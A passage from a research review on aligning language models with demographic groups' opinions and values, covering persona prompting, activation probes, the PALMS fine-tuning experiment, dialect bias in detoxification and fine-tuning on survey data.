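The comparison doesn't show which part of instruction tuning is responsible for the uneven effect, because the study didn't vary the parts separately. The assistants also received the prompt in their chat format, while the base models received plain text. In their abstract, Occhipinti and colleagues call instruction tuning "a possible source" of the effect. The evidence supports that wording better than their later statement that instruction tuning introduces the effect.

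The base models' gains are also partly a general correction, since these models overrated offensiveness and most personas lowered their ratings. The gain does not come only from spreading probability widely, because it grew to 0.032 when the team compared only the model's most likely answer with the group's most common one. But without a persona, the base models were 0.077 behind the assistants. On average, a base model with a persona therefore still matches a group less well than an assistant without one, so a deployer would gain nothing by switching to a base model.

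### Adding more detail to the persona

If describing someone by one or two traits produces a stereotype, a fuller description might produce answers closer to a real person's. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested this in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their five tasks included five to nine facts about each annotator, such as religion, income or whether they had children, and they tried every combination of these facts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

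Agreement usually peaked when the prompt included one to three attributes, and including all of them was never best. Personas helped most on toxicity, where four of the five models improved. Mistral's score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five did best with no persona, and adding race lowered Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252. Adding the annotator's age raised Mistral's accuracy at naming the emotion in a text by 12.9 percentage points, while every persona made Gemma and DeepSeek worse at this task.

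The comparison somewhat favours short prompts. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes out of eight but only one way to use all eight, so the best pair has more chances to score well by luck. Luck can't fully explain why short prompts did best, because there are 70 ways to choose four attributes, and no model scored best with four on toxicity. Longer prompts sometimes did best on other tasks, such as sentiment, where DeepSeek's best prompt used five attributes.

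Kamruzzaman and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which attributes help. The attributes that explained most of the disagreement among human annotators did not reliably improve a model. A deployer would therefore have to test personas against real ratings from the group, and those ratings would provide some of the data it needs for fine-tuning.

Adding race improved the Qwen model's agreement on offensiveness from 0.205 to 0.256, using ratings from the same source as the 23-model test. This seems to conflict with that test, but the score covers all annotators together, and several of the datasets have mostly White annotators, so agreement with Black annotators could still have fallen.

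### Outsiders' views and flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, had people and models answer in their own words rather than on a rating scale. They tested four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and recruited 3,200 participants. The study covered 16 American identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The team then checked which of these two sets of answers the models' answers resembled more.

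One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Most other identities showed no such consistent pattern. Asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

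Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Authors rarely state their identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often appears in text about blind people by someone else. If this is right, prompting with a name should work better than prompting with a label, because people's names often appear beside text they wrote. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model, and names helped less for White identities.

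The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. The team sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", though one participant used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because at 1.4 GPT-4 began to write nonsense and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

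Instruction tuning is a better candidate for the cause of flattening than cross-entropy, which is the paper's explanation, because a model minimises cross-entropy by matching the whole spread of answers. The base models in the 23-model test averaged 0.919 and the assistants 0.274, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over the options. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two causes because all four of their models had received further training after pretraining.

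They found little misportrayal on rating tasks, which seems at odds with the harm to Black annotators in the larger test. But they used only three messages to study toxicity, while Occhipinti and colleagues used 1,500 comments. An average effect of a few hundredths would be hard to detect with three messages.

### Reading opinions from inside the model

A persona prompt can fail because the model learned too little about the group, or because it learned enough but doesn't use that knowledge when it answers. In the second case, further training might need to teach the model very little. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for opinions that models encode but do not express.

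As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The last step, the unembedding, turns the final list x into probabilities for the next token. Token v's probability is proportional to exp(u_v · x), where u_v is a list of weights for that token. A linear probe skips this step. It takes the activations x from some layer and gives answer option k a probability proportional to exp(θ_k · x), where θ_k is a list of weights for that option. The researchers fit these weights to a group's real survey answers and leave the model unchanged. In Mistral 7B, x has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for a three-option question needs only 12,288 weights.

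Across 22 demographic groups, the probes' predictions matched the human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computing. The information they used appeared rapidly in the middle layers, and the team traced the gap between the probes' predictions and the models' answers to the unembedding.

A probe that learns from survey answers could itself supply some of the knowledge, so Jahanparast and colleagues also changed the models' activations directly. They found features in the attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the models' answers closer to or further from a group's answers. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) found some further support when they tested seven models on six national elections. Reading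 the models' internal representations was sometimes, but not always, better than relying on their answers.

However, a probe can match survey answers more closely without capturing how groups differ. *Readable, Faithful, Used* tested this on Mistral 7B with narrower groups, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49. For groups defined by age and party, the model's own answers were at a distance of 0.300 from the survey results, and a probe reduced this to 0.211. But averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question gave 0.133, without using any information about the group in question. The probe's rankings of which groups agreed most with a given statement also had a correlation of 0.07 or less with the true order, no better than the model's own answers. Much of the probe's advantage in this test seems to come from capturing how people in general answer a question.

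This finding comes from one small model and a different set of groups, so it does not refute the ICLR result. But it makes it risky to treat the 52% to 66% improvement as a measure of hidden knowledge about groups.

A probe may well make fine-tuning unnecessary for someone who only wants to estimate survey results. The probe still needs real answers to train on, and it outputs only percentages, so it doesn't change how a deployer's chatbot writes. If the main fault is in the unembedding, fine-tuning on a small dataset could still work well, because the training would mostly have to connect information the model already has to the answer.

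How much information a model can draw on in its answers depends on the group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* also compared the distances between groups in Mistral's internal representations with the distances between those groups' survey answers. The correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion, so better access to what the model has already learned may not be enough for the latter.

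## Fine-tuning on eighty written answers (the PALMS experiment)

Unlike persona prompts and probes, targeted fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The idea that it could work with a small hand-written dataset goes back to *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021). At OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers that expressed a chosen set of values. They hoped that many organisations could use the process, including the groups that model developers most often harm or overlook.

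According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the process grew out of work for a customer who wanted respectful behaviour from the model. The finished dataset takes up about 120 kilobytes, roughly one part in five million of GPT-3's training text. (The percentage in the announcement is a hundred times too small.)

### How PALMS works

The process has seven steps, and the topic of beauty shows what each one involves.

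1. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, including health, politics, relationships and terrorism. Beauty came under "human characteristics and behavior".
2. They wrote a position on each topic. On beauty, the model should oppose unhealthy standards and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"). The other ten addressed topics on which the model had done badly at first, and one of these was "What makes a person beautiful?"
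4. A professional writer answered the questions, working from the researchers' outlines for those ten. The answer on beauty explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. Some people care most about faces, and others about personality or body shape.
5. They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, by running each through the 80 pairs twice. The training gave the answers ten times the weight of the questions.
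6. They tested the models on new questions, five per topic. One was "Who is the most beautiful person?" The largest base model described an old man without a wife who is still "healthy, wealthy and wise". The fine-tuned version replied that it depends on whom you ask.
7. They used the results on a separate set of questions to improve the dataset, then trained again. They went through this cycle once.

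Each model answered the 40 test questions three times. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position, without knowing which model had produced the answer. Perspective, an automated tool, estimated how likely a reader would be to find each answer toxic. Solaiman and Dennison also recorded the most common word each model used to describe women, Muslims, Black people and other groups. For comparison, they tested the base models and control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

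The quality of the writing seems to have mattered. In a first attempt, a researcher wrote the training answers herself, and the model's output was correspondingly poor and tended to be more biased. The guidelines for the professional writer specified an encyclopaedic style with perfect grammar and no first person, anecdotes or colloquialisms.

### A deployment limit written as training data

Opposing unhealthy beauty standards is a value that a developer could want in almost any product. The position on health is more like a rule for particular deployments. Under it, the model should not diagnose medical conditions or recommend treatment, partly because California requires a licence for both. PALMS turns both positions into training data in the same way. The health rule suits a chatbot for the general public, but a hospital would not want it in a tool that helps doctors compare diagnoses.

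When asked how to treat cancer, the largest base model recommended sugar, meat and fat, and claimed that oncologists learn almost nothing about nutrition. The fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed surgery, chemotherapy and radiation as possible treatments. Solaiman and Dennison point out that even this list could count as medical advice, so the training had not settled exactly how much the model should say about treatment.

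Fine-tuning is a clumsy way to set a limit that may change, because each change requires new answers and new training. In 2021 there was little alternative. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so a rule in the prompt was only more text to continue, and the prompt was too short to hold all 80 examples. Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether examples in a longer prompt would work as well as fine-tuning. Current models accept far longer prompts and are much better at following written instructions, so deployers can first try putting the limit in the prompt, which takes less work.

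### What changed in GPT-3

The fine-tuned models matched the positions better than the base and control models did, and the improvement was greatest in the largest models. The 175-billion-parameter model received these average ratings:

| Topic | Base model | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
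| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

There were only 15 answers per topic, so small differences between topics mean little. The large gain on human characteristics may partly reflect overlap with the training data. The fine-tuned answer about the most beautiful person has the same structure as the training answer on beauty: it lists what some people believe, then what others believe, then what still others believe. But 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. The score for politics rose by 1.20, although none of the five targeted pairs that Solaiman and Dennison published is about politics.

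A harmful answer could still receive a rating near 4. In one test question, a child describes sexual abuse by a teacher. The fine-tuned model recognised the abuse and named people the child could tell, but it told the child to be "very grateful" for the chance to make a choice. Solaiman and Dennison chose this example because its rating was close to the topic's average.

Toxicity scores fell too. The largest base model had the highest average score and the largest fine-tuned model had the lowest, with the control models in between. On 17 of 18 tests of general ability, such as arithmetic, trivia and completing stories, the largest model's score changed by less than two percentage points. The biggest loss was in six-digit addition, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.6%. Solaiman and Dennison skipped some standard language tests for lack of time.

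The word associations improved less clearly. The base models' most common words for women included "Mom" and a sexist slur, while some of the fine-tuned models produced more neutral words such as "Independent". New biases also appeared. The largest fine-tuned model's top word for Muslims was "Heterosexual", and a smaller one's top word for Jewish people was "Intelligence". Two of the smaller fine-tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. However, a single top word per group is a noisy measure. For example, the largest fine-tuned model's top word for men was "Computer".

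The control models don't show why the ratings rose. The published samples of their training text are news and encyclopaedia passages without questions, so these models were not trained to answer questions. The 80 pairs may have taught GPT-3 to give direct, careful replies, which would raise its ratings on most of these topics even if it learned nothing about values. A model fine-tuned on 80 neutral questions and answers would have been a better control. Solaiman and Dennison suggest another control, fine-tuned on answers that express the opposite values.

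The PALMS evidence on how many examples are enough has a similar weakness. In early trials on the largest model, performance levelled off at around 60 examples, but the researchers were measuring punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question. They also suggest that larger models will need fewer examples to change their behaviour, but this is a guess, since they tried different numbers of examples only on the largest model.

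### Whether the views must already be in the model

The models did well on questions unlike those in the dataset, so they must have drawn on something beyond the 80 answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the models extended views already present in GPT-3's pretraining text. They therefore suggest that PALMS could support nearly any position, because that text is so broad, but they warn that the process may have difficulty with underrepresented cultures.

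The warning is serious for a method meant to help overlooked groups. English-language websites contain a lot of writing about beauty being subjective, so a few examples may be enough to bring that idea out in the model's answers. If a community has published little about its own customs, the model has much less to draw on, and 80 answers can't cover everything users will ask.

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *CARE*. They collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate models' answers. They trained four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, to prefer the best-rated answer to each question over the worst. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10, and its scores agreed closely with native speakers' ratings.

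Guo and colleagues conclude that this training helps only if a model already has basic knowledge of the culture. Mistral 7B fits that conclusion, since it started at 2.34 on Japanese culture and gained 0.01. Llama 3.1 8B fits less well. It also started low (2.63 on Japanese culture and 3.78 on Chinese) but gained more than any other model on all three cultures, including 1.10 on Chinese. A model with a low starting score may therefore still have knowledge that training can bring out, much as the probing studies suggested for opinions.

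A version of Llama with further pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese scored 5.69 on Japanese culture, while training the original Llama on the native speakers' ratings raised its score only to 3.11. Combining the two gave 6.01. The comparison can't separate the effect of the further pretraining from that of the Japanese instruction tuning, but it suggests that a few thousand examples are a poor substitute for a large amount of text.

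The same study also tested fine-tuning on written answers, which is closer to what PALMS did. This barely changed Llama's score on Chinese culture (3.78 to 3.81) and lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 7.29 to 5.40. These models were already assistants, so they had less to gain than GPT-3 from learning how to answer a question, and fine-tuning could more easily make their answers worse. CARE also largely tests knowledge of customs, proverbs and everyday life, and fine-tuning might change a model's values more easily than it teaches the model new facts.

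*NileChat* (2025) raises the same concern that small datasets may not change cultural biases from pretraining. Its developers continued pretraining a multilingual model on real and synthetic text about local communities, and the resulting model beat larger models on most tests. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that models fail on culture because the cultural information in their training data is too scarce or too concentrated.

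### Who chose the values

Solaiman and Dennison wrote the positions themselves, using American law and international human rights law, the lens they "felt able to model". Their notes cite American rules on the age of consent, vaccination, elder abuse and terrorism. OpenAI also lists Western social movements, such as the American civil rights movement, as a source. The company believed customers should choose the values for their particular applications, as long as their choices were compatible with OpenAI's Charter.

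The American perspective also affects answers outside the legal topics. When asked when to propose marriage, the fine-tuned model told the user to consider both partners' feelings and readiness. Solaiman and Dennison comment that treating love as the basis of marriage can impose a Western belief on people with other traditions. They also tried to avoid taking sides in politics, but they acknowledge in their position on injustice that having no position "is still a position".

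The people who rated the answers were 74% White and 6% Black, and none was over 54. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) criticise this lack of diversity and the labour, time and money the process requires, though they think the general approach is useful. A more varied panel would probably have changed little by itself, because the raters judged how well each answer matched positions that someone else had written. Solaiman and Dennison themselves say that members of a community must inform the positions that affect it. Later projects try to do this by using training data made by the people concerned.

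Johnson and colleagues also asked untuned GPT-3 to summarise speeches, laws and other documents from outside mainstream American culture, and looked for changes in the values expressed. Its summary of an Australian firearms law included a warning about a loss of liberty. It summarised a speech by Angela Merkel in support of admitting refugees as an argument for limiting immigration. Almost every batch of three to five summaries contained at least one such change.

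This is weak evidence of a general American bias, since the team picked the texts and judged the summaries itself. Some changes may have come from bad summarizing rather than bias, especially in languages GPT-3 handled poorly. Still, the examples show why a deployer outside the United States could not assume that GPT-3 would preserve local values by default.

### Detoxification and minority voices

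The style of the 80 answers is also a choice. They had to use perfect grammar and no colloquialisms, which leaves out the way many people write, and Solaiman and Dennison did not test their models on dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) ran dialect tests on methods that make a model's output less toxic.

The team applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. One fine-tuned the model on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Two used labelled comments to steer the model as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier scored least toxic. To test how well the models still handled different kinds of English, the team measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy that pretraining minimises. Lower is better, and a perplexity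 of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

The team used harmless tweets in African American Language, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mention minority identities. The filter could not change perplexity, but the other three methods all raised it most on the minority texts. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American Language as on White-Aligned English, and at the strongest setting of another method it was almost 400 times as high.

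Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but its quality was lower, especially when the tweet was in African American Language. In particular, these models tended to change the subject.

The team traces the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American Language often mistake it for toxic speech. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those minorities appear often in comments labelled toxic. A method that avoids text resembling the toxic examples will therefore also avoid the dialect and the identity words.

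PALMS did not train on toxicity labels, so it might not have the same fault. But it used Perspective to measure success, and Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that Perspective is more likely to flag African American English and identity terms as toxic. A fine-tuned model could get a lower toxicity score partly by avoiding the language of the people the values are meant to protect. The human ratings might not reveal this, since all the test questions were in standard English.

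The problem persisted after GPT-2. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports moderate to strong bias against African American Language in the reward models that guide instruction tuning.

### What became of the idea

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* says OpenAI had recently begun to test values-targeted fine-tuning. The company's main approach soon became the much larger instruction tuning that Ouyang and colleagues describe. The written positions have a clearer successor in the long documents that large developers now publish on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. As in PALMS, the developer decides what the document contains, but developers now use far more training to shape the model's behaviour.

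There appears to be no published repeat of PALMS for an underrepresented culture, but two later projects have tested parts of the idea.

*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) is the closer of the two in method. Annotators wrote 1,800 Japanese questions that need careful answers, and a reference answer to each. The team added 1,464 of these pairs to more than 130,000 general examples and fine-tuned a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell from 44.5% to 27.4%, and to 15.3% when the team repeated the careful answers 16 times in the training data. Scores for general usefulness did not fall.

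This shows that fine-tuning on hand-written answers can work outside English, although GPT-4 did the scoring. It is weaker evidence about overlooked cultures, because Japanese has a large written record online. The model answers also followed guidance from the G7, a group of rich democracies, and only 27% of the collected data contained anything specific to a culture.

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, Sri Lanka. They surveyed 205 people in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. They then used GPT-5 Mini to turn Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short scenarios illustrating these values, and Google Translate to translate the scenarios into Sinhala. In the main test, models had to choose which of two statements was justifiable in a given situation, and could also answer "both" or "neither".

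Fine-tuning all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 86.3%. But 18.2% of the base model's replies were not in a usable form, compared with none after fine-tuning. If the base model had done as well on those as on the rest, it would have scored about 75%, so roughly half of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Fine-tuning on the same data lowered the accuracy of another model, Aya Expanse, from 73.4% to 56.9%. Muthugala and colleagues think Aya needed different training settings, and note that it did well at explaining the values in its own words.

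Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters and no Sri Lankan fine-tuning, scored 95.3%. Many of the 40 values, such as health and determination, are common in other countries too, so a model could score high without knowing much about Sri Lanka in particular.

The project also has the same problem of who picks the values. Keeping only the values a majority endorses can drop one that matters a great deal to a minority. Tamil speakers took part in the survey, but the training data and the test are only in Sinhala and English.

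Developers can also train a model directly on survey answers, without first turning them into a list of approved values. Early results are mixed. *PALMs* (2026), which describes a method unrelated to PALMS despite the similar name, compares how well several models fit national populations. In that comparison, CultureLLM, a model fine-tuned on survey data, often did worse than models without such training.

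## Fine-tuning on survey answers from American subgroups (the SubPOP experiment)

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on the results of opinion surveys that record which groups respondents belong to. They wanted to help survey researchers use the models' predictions to try out questions and decide which subgroups to sample more heavily before paying for a full survey. They do not propose replacing human respondents.

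### From polls to training data

A survey links each answer to the respondent's groups, which web text rarely does. Pollsters also weight the responses so that the sample resembles the population. The results show what share of a group chose each answer, so a model can learn how much the group's members disagree.

The SubPOP dataset contains 3,362 multiple-choice questions. The 3,229 training questions come from 53 Pew surveys on subjects such as online dating, religion and artificial intelligence. The other 133, which the team kept for testing, come from the General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago. The dataset records how answers were distributed within each of 22 subgroups, giving about 70,000 distributions in all. Members of each subgroup share one trait, such as living in the South, earning less than $30,000 or being Hindu.

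A training prompt begins with a question about the subgroup's trait and its answer, such as "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" and "South". The survey question follows, for example how likely it is that a woman will lose a promotion to a less qualified man. Training moves the probability the model gives each answer letter towards the share of Southerners who chose that option. The team used LoRA to fine-tune four base models this way: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

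### Training on the whole answer distribution

The training loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the share of the group that chose option a, and q(a) is the model's probability for it, the loss for one question is

loss = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

which is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose a group splits 60%, 30% and 10% over three options, and the model gives them 90%, 8% and 2%. The loss is

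0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.08) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02) = −0.243 + 0.397 + 0.161 ≈ 0.31 nats

Nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural. The model correctly identifies the most popular answer but is penalized for giving too little probability to the other two.

A simpler method, used by CultureLLM, trains the model only on each group's most common answer. The loss is then −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives that answer. The overconfident model has a loss of 0.11, while a model that gives the true 60% has a loss of 0.51, so training favors overconfidence. When Suh and colleagues tried this method on Llama 2 7B, the average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 from a persona prompt without training. Training on the full distributions reduced it to 0.106.

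The KL divergence differs from the cross-entropy used in pretraining only by the entropy of the human answers, which training can't change, so this fine-tuning differs from pretraining in its data. In the earlier example of a majority and a minority, a prompt that names the minority would have the minority's 20% as its target instead of the pooled 65%. SubPOP also gives every subgroup the same number of examples, however few Americans belong to it.

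### Results against prompts and the human floor

The team tested the models on the General Social Survey questions and on about 500 OpinionQA questions where subgroups disagree strongly. Even a perfect model would not match a survey exactly, because another sample of the same group would answer slightly differently. To estimate this unavoidable error, the team repeatedly resampled each group's respondents and measured how much the results varied.

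| Average distance from human answers | OpinionQA, Llama 2 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 70B | General Social Survey, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best of three persona prompts | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Prompt with five example distributions | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human sampling floor | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

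Fine-tuning reduced Llama 3 70B's distance on OpinionQA by 0.044, about 41% of the 0.107 gap between its starting distance of 0.138 and the floor of 0.031. On the General Social Survey, fine-tuning closed about half of the gap. That result is more reassuring because another institution wrote the questions and recruited the respondents. The abstract gives a reduction in distance of up to 46%, but the paper's main results show 32% to 40% on OpinionQA compared with the best prompt.

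Training on a community's own writing did not work as well. Modular Pluralism uses several models trained on text from different communities. Each comments on a question, and another model uses the most fitting comment to answer it. This method predicted a group's most common answer more often than a persona prompt did, but its distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, worse than giving every option equal probability. The large distance is probably partly due to the final model, an assistant that tends to put nearly all its probability on one answer.

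Fine-tuning can largely undo that overconfidence. It took the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 0.308 to 0.109 on OpinionQA, almost level with the base model. On the General Social Survey, the chat version still did worse than the base model, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

These prompts all ran on models from 2023 and 2024, and only the prompt with examples asked for a whole distribution. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked newer models to state a group's percentages directly. Without any fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.6 came 54% closer to the human answers than an even spread. The fine-tuned Llama 3 70B came 47% closer on OpinionQA and 54% closer on the General Social Survey. This is only a rough comparison, because the questions differ and Claude's training data may have included the published results of a 2019 poll. But someone who needs a quick estimate of a group's opinions today should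 probably ask a strong assistant for percentages before training anything.

### New subgroups and new topics

The team also tested Llama 2 7B on 23 subgroups that were absent from the training prompts. On average it closed 43% of the gap between the persona prompt and the floor, compared with 47% for the 22 subgroups in the training data. No training prompt mentioned age, yet the model closed between 38% and 55% of the gap for the four age groups. It closed the least of the gap for people who gave their race as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

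The model had not encountered these subgroups' labels in training, but it had been trained on answers from their members. For example, the women, Protestants and Republicans in the training data included people over 65. A community that pollsters rarely reach would be a harder test. Among the subgroups used in training, fine-tuning improved predictions least for Muslims and Hindus, who each make up less than 1% of Pew's respondents.

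The distance could also have shrunk only because the model had learned how Americans in general answer polls. To check, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's answers when the prompt named a different group. Among people, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. Unlike the model before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern, even though its training data included only two of the six education groups.

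The model therefore responds to the group's name, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that. A model trained on the same surveys without group labels would have been a useful comparison.

None of the training surveys was about guns, so Pew's gun survey is a good test of a new topic. The distance fell by 24% for Llama 2 7B, its smallest improvement on any of the 14 OpinionQA surveys. But it fell by 37% for Llama 3 70B, more than on most of the other surveys, so there is no clear sign that new topics are harder.

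Neither test measures whether the model can predict later opinions, which matters for a tool meant to predict the results of future surveys. Twelve of the 14 OpinionQA surveys are older than all the training surveys, and the General Social Survey questions date from 2022, within the period the training data covers.

### How much survey data is enough

A random quarter of the training data produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement. The gains then slowed but did not stop. For Mistral 7B, the team fitted the curve

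distance = 0.157 × x^(−0.103)

where x is the percentage of the dataset used. Doubling the data reduces the distance by only about 7%. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would bring it to 0.07, still more than twice the floor.

Pew runs about 20 surveys a year, and each survey in the training set supplied about 61 questions. At that rate, collecting the extra data from new Pew questions alone would take more than 60 years. Adding other pollsters or more subgroups would be faster. The estimate also assumes that a curve fitted on 25% to 100% of the data still holds for much larger datasets.

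### Improving on a small survey (Distribution Shift Alignment)

A survey organisation may have already asked a question, but of too few people to learn much about small subgroups. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) point out in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that fine-tuning is worthwhile in this case only if it gives more accurate estimates than the small sample itself.

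Another study took 20 questions from each of five surveys, including the World Values Survey and two Chinese surveys. It drew random samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and treated the full surveys as the truth. Respondents belonged to the same subgroup only if they matched on all of five or six traits, so many subgroups were tiny. The sample's average distance from the truth was 0.135. Fine-tuning in the manner of SubPOP reduced this to 0.121 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but increased it to 0.139 with Llama 3 8B. These distances aren't comparable with SubPOP's because the questions and answer scales differ. Across the five surveys, this kind of fine-tuning improved on the sample for only 48% to 63% of subgroups.

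Distribution Shift Alignment adds a second stage of training. Suppose the sample contains only 12 older rural women with left-wing views, but 80 urban women who match them on everything else. Twelve answers are too few to estimate the rural women's opinions reliably. But the sample also contains many other pairs of subgroups that differ only in whether they are rural or urban, and together these give a steadier estimate of how that difference shifts opinion. The method ranks the model's predicted answers in each subgroup from lowest to highest and compares the scores at the same rank, for example at the median. It applies the resulting shift to the prediction for the urban women to get a target for the rural women, then trains the model to move only the rural women's prediction toward that target.

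With this stage, the distance fell to 0.106 for the Qwen model and 0.113 for Llama. The predictions were more accurate than the sample for 94% to 99% of subgroups, and the method needed 53% to 69% less survey data to reach similar accuracy. Its advantage was marginal when the sample was large, and it helped less with new countries than with new questions, probably because the shifts it had learned were specific to the original population.

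The method assumes that a trait shifts opinion the same way regardless of a person's other traits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real traits are often related and report that the method works anyway. But the assumption could distort predictions for underrepresented groups. If religion affects the politics of Black and White Americans differently, the shift estimated from everyone together will mostly reflect White respondents, and training will push predictions for Black respondents towards that shift. The study also doesn't compare the method with multilevel regression, a standard statistical technique that similarly borrows information between subgroups.

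### Biased samples and ordinary statistical models

Many researchers can't afford a random sample and survey whoever is easiest to reach. A language model might fill in some of what such a sample leaves out, because its pretraining text covers more of the population. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested this by predicting how people voted in Germany's 2017 election from their age, income, ideology, party identification and other survey answers. They compared fine-tuned small Llama models with GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune, and with ordinary statistical models such as logistic regression and CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

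With random training samples, the best method depended on the sample's size. When the sample was below 5% of the survey's participants, using a language model without fine-tuning was a reasonable choice. From about 5% to 40%, the fine-tuned Llama clearly beat the ordinary models. The ordinary models caught up as the sample approached 80%, and they need far less computing power.

The team then trained on three biased samples and tested every method on the whole electorate:

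- **Students (6% of participants).** The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters came closer to the true vote shares than CatBoost or GPT-4o did. Without party identification among the inputs, their predictions drifted towards the students' more left-leaning votes.
- **Residents of Thuringia, an eastern state (5%).** The largest Llama predicted individual votes better than the ordinary models, but its vote shares were about as far off as theirs. Both copied the state's politics, giving too many votes to the conservative CDU/CSU and too few to the Greens.
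- **Unemployed people (2%).** GPT-4o did slightly better than everything else, and the fine-tuned models did no better than the ordinary ones.

The student result is encouraging, but the fine-tuned Llama also beat the ordinary models on random samples of about that size, so part of its advantage probably comes from coping better with little data rather than with bias. None of the methods was accurate enough to rely on. With biased samples, even the best often scored below 0.6 out of 1 on a measure that gives small and large parties equal weight.

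Whether the question is new matters as much as the sample. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) compared three methods on individual answers to OpinionQA questions, including XGBoost, which is similar to CatBoost, and a small neural network that links people to their subgroups and to the answers they chose.

| Task | XGBoost | Best fine-tuned language model | Small network |
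|---|---|---|---|
| New people, questions already asked | 50.2% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Known people, missing answers | 50.2% | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| New questions | not possible | 51.8% | 50.1% |

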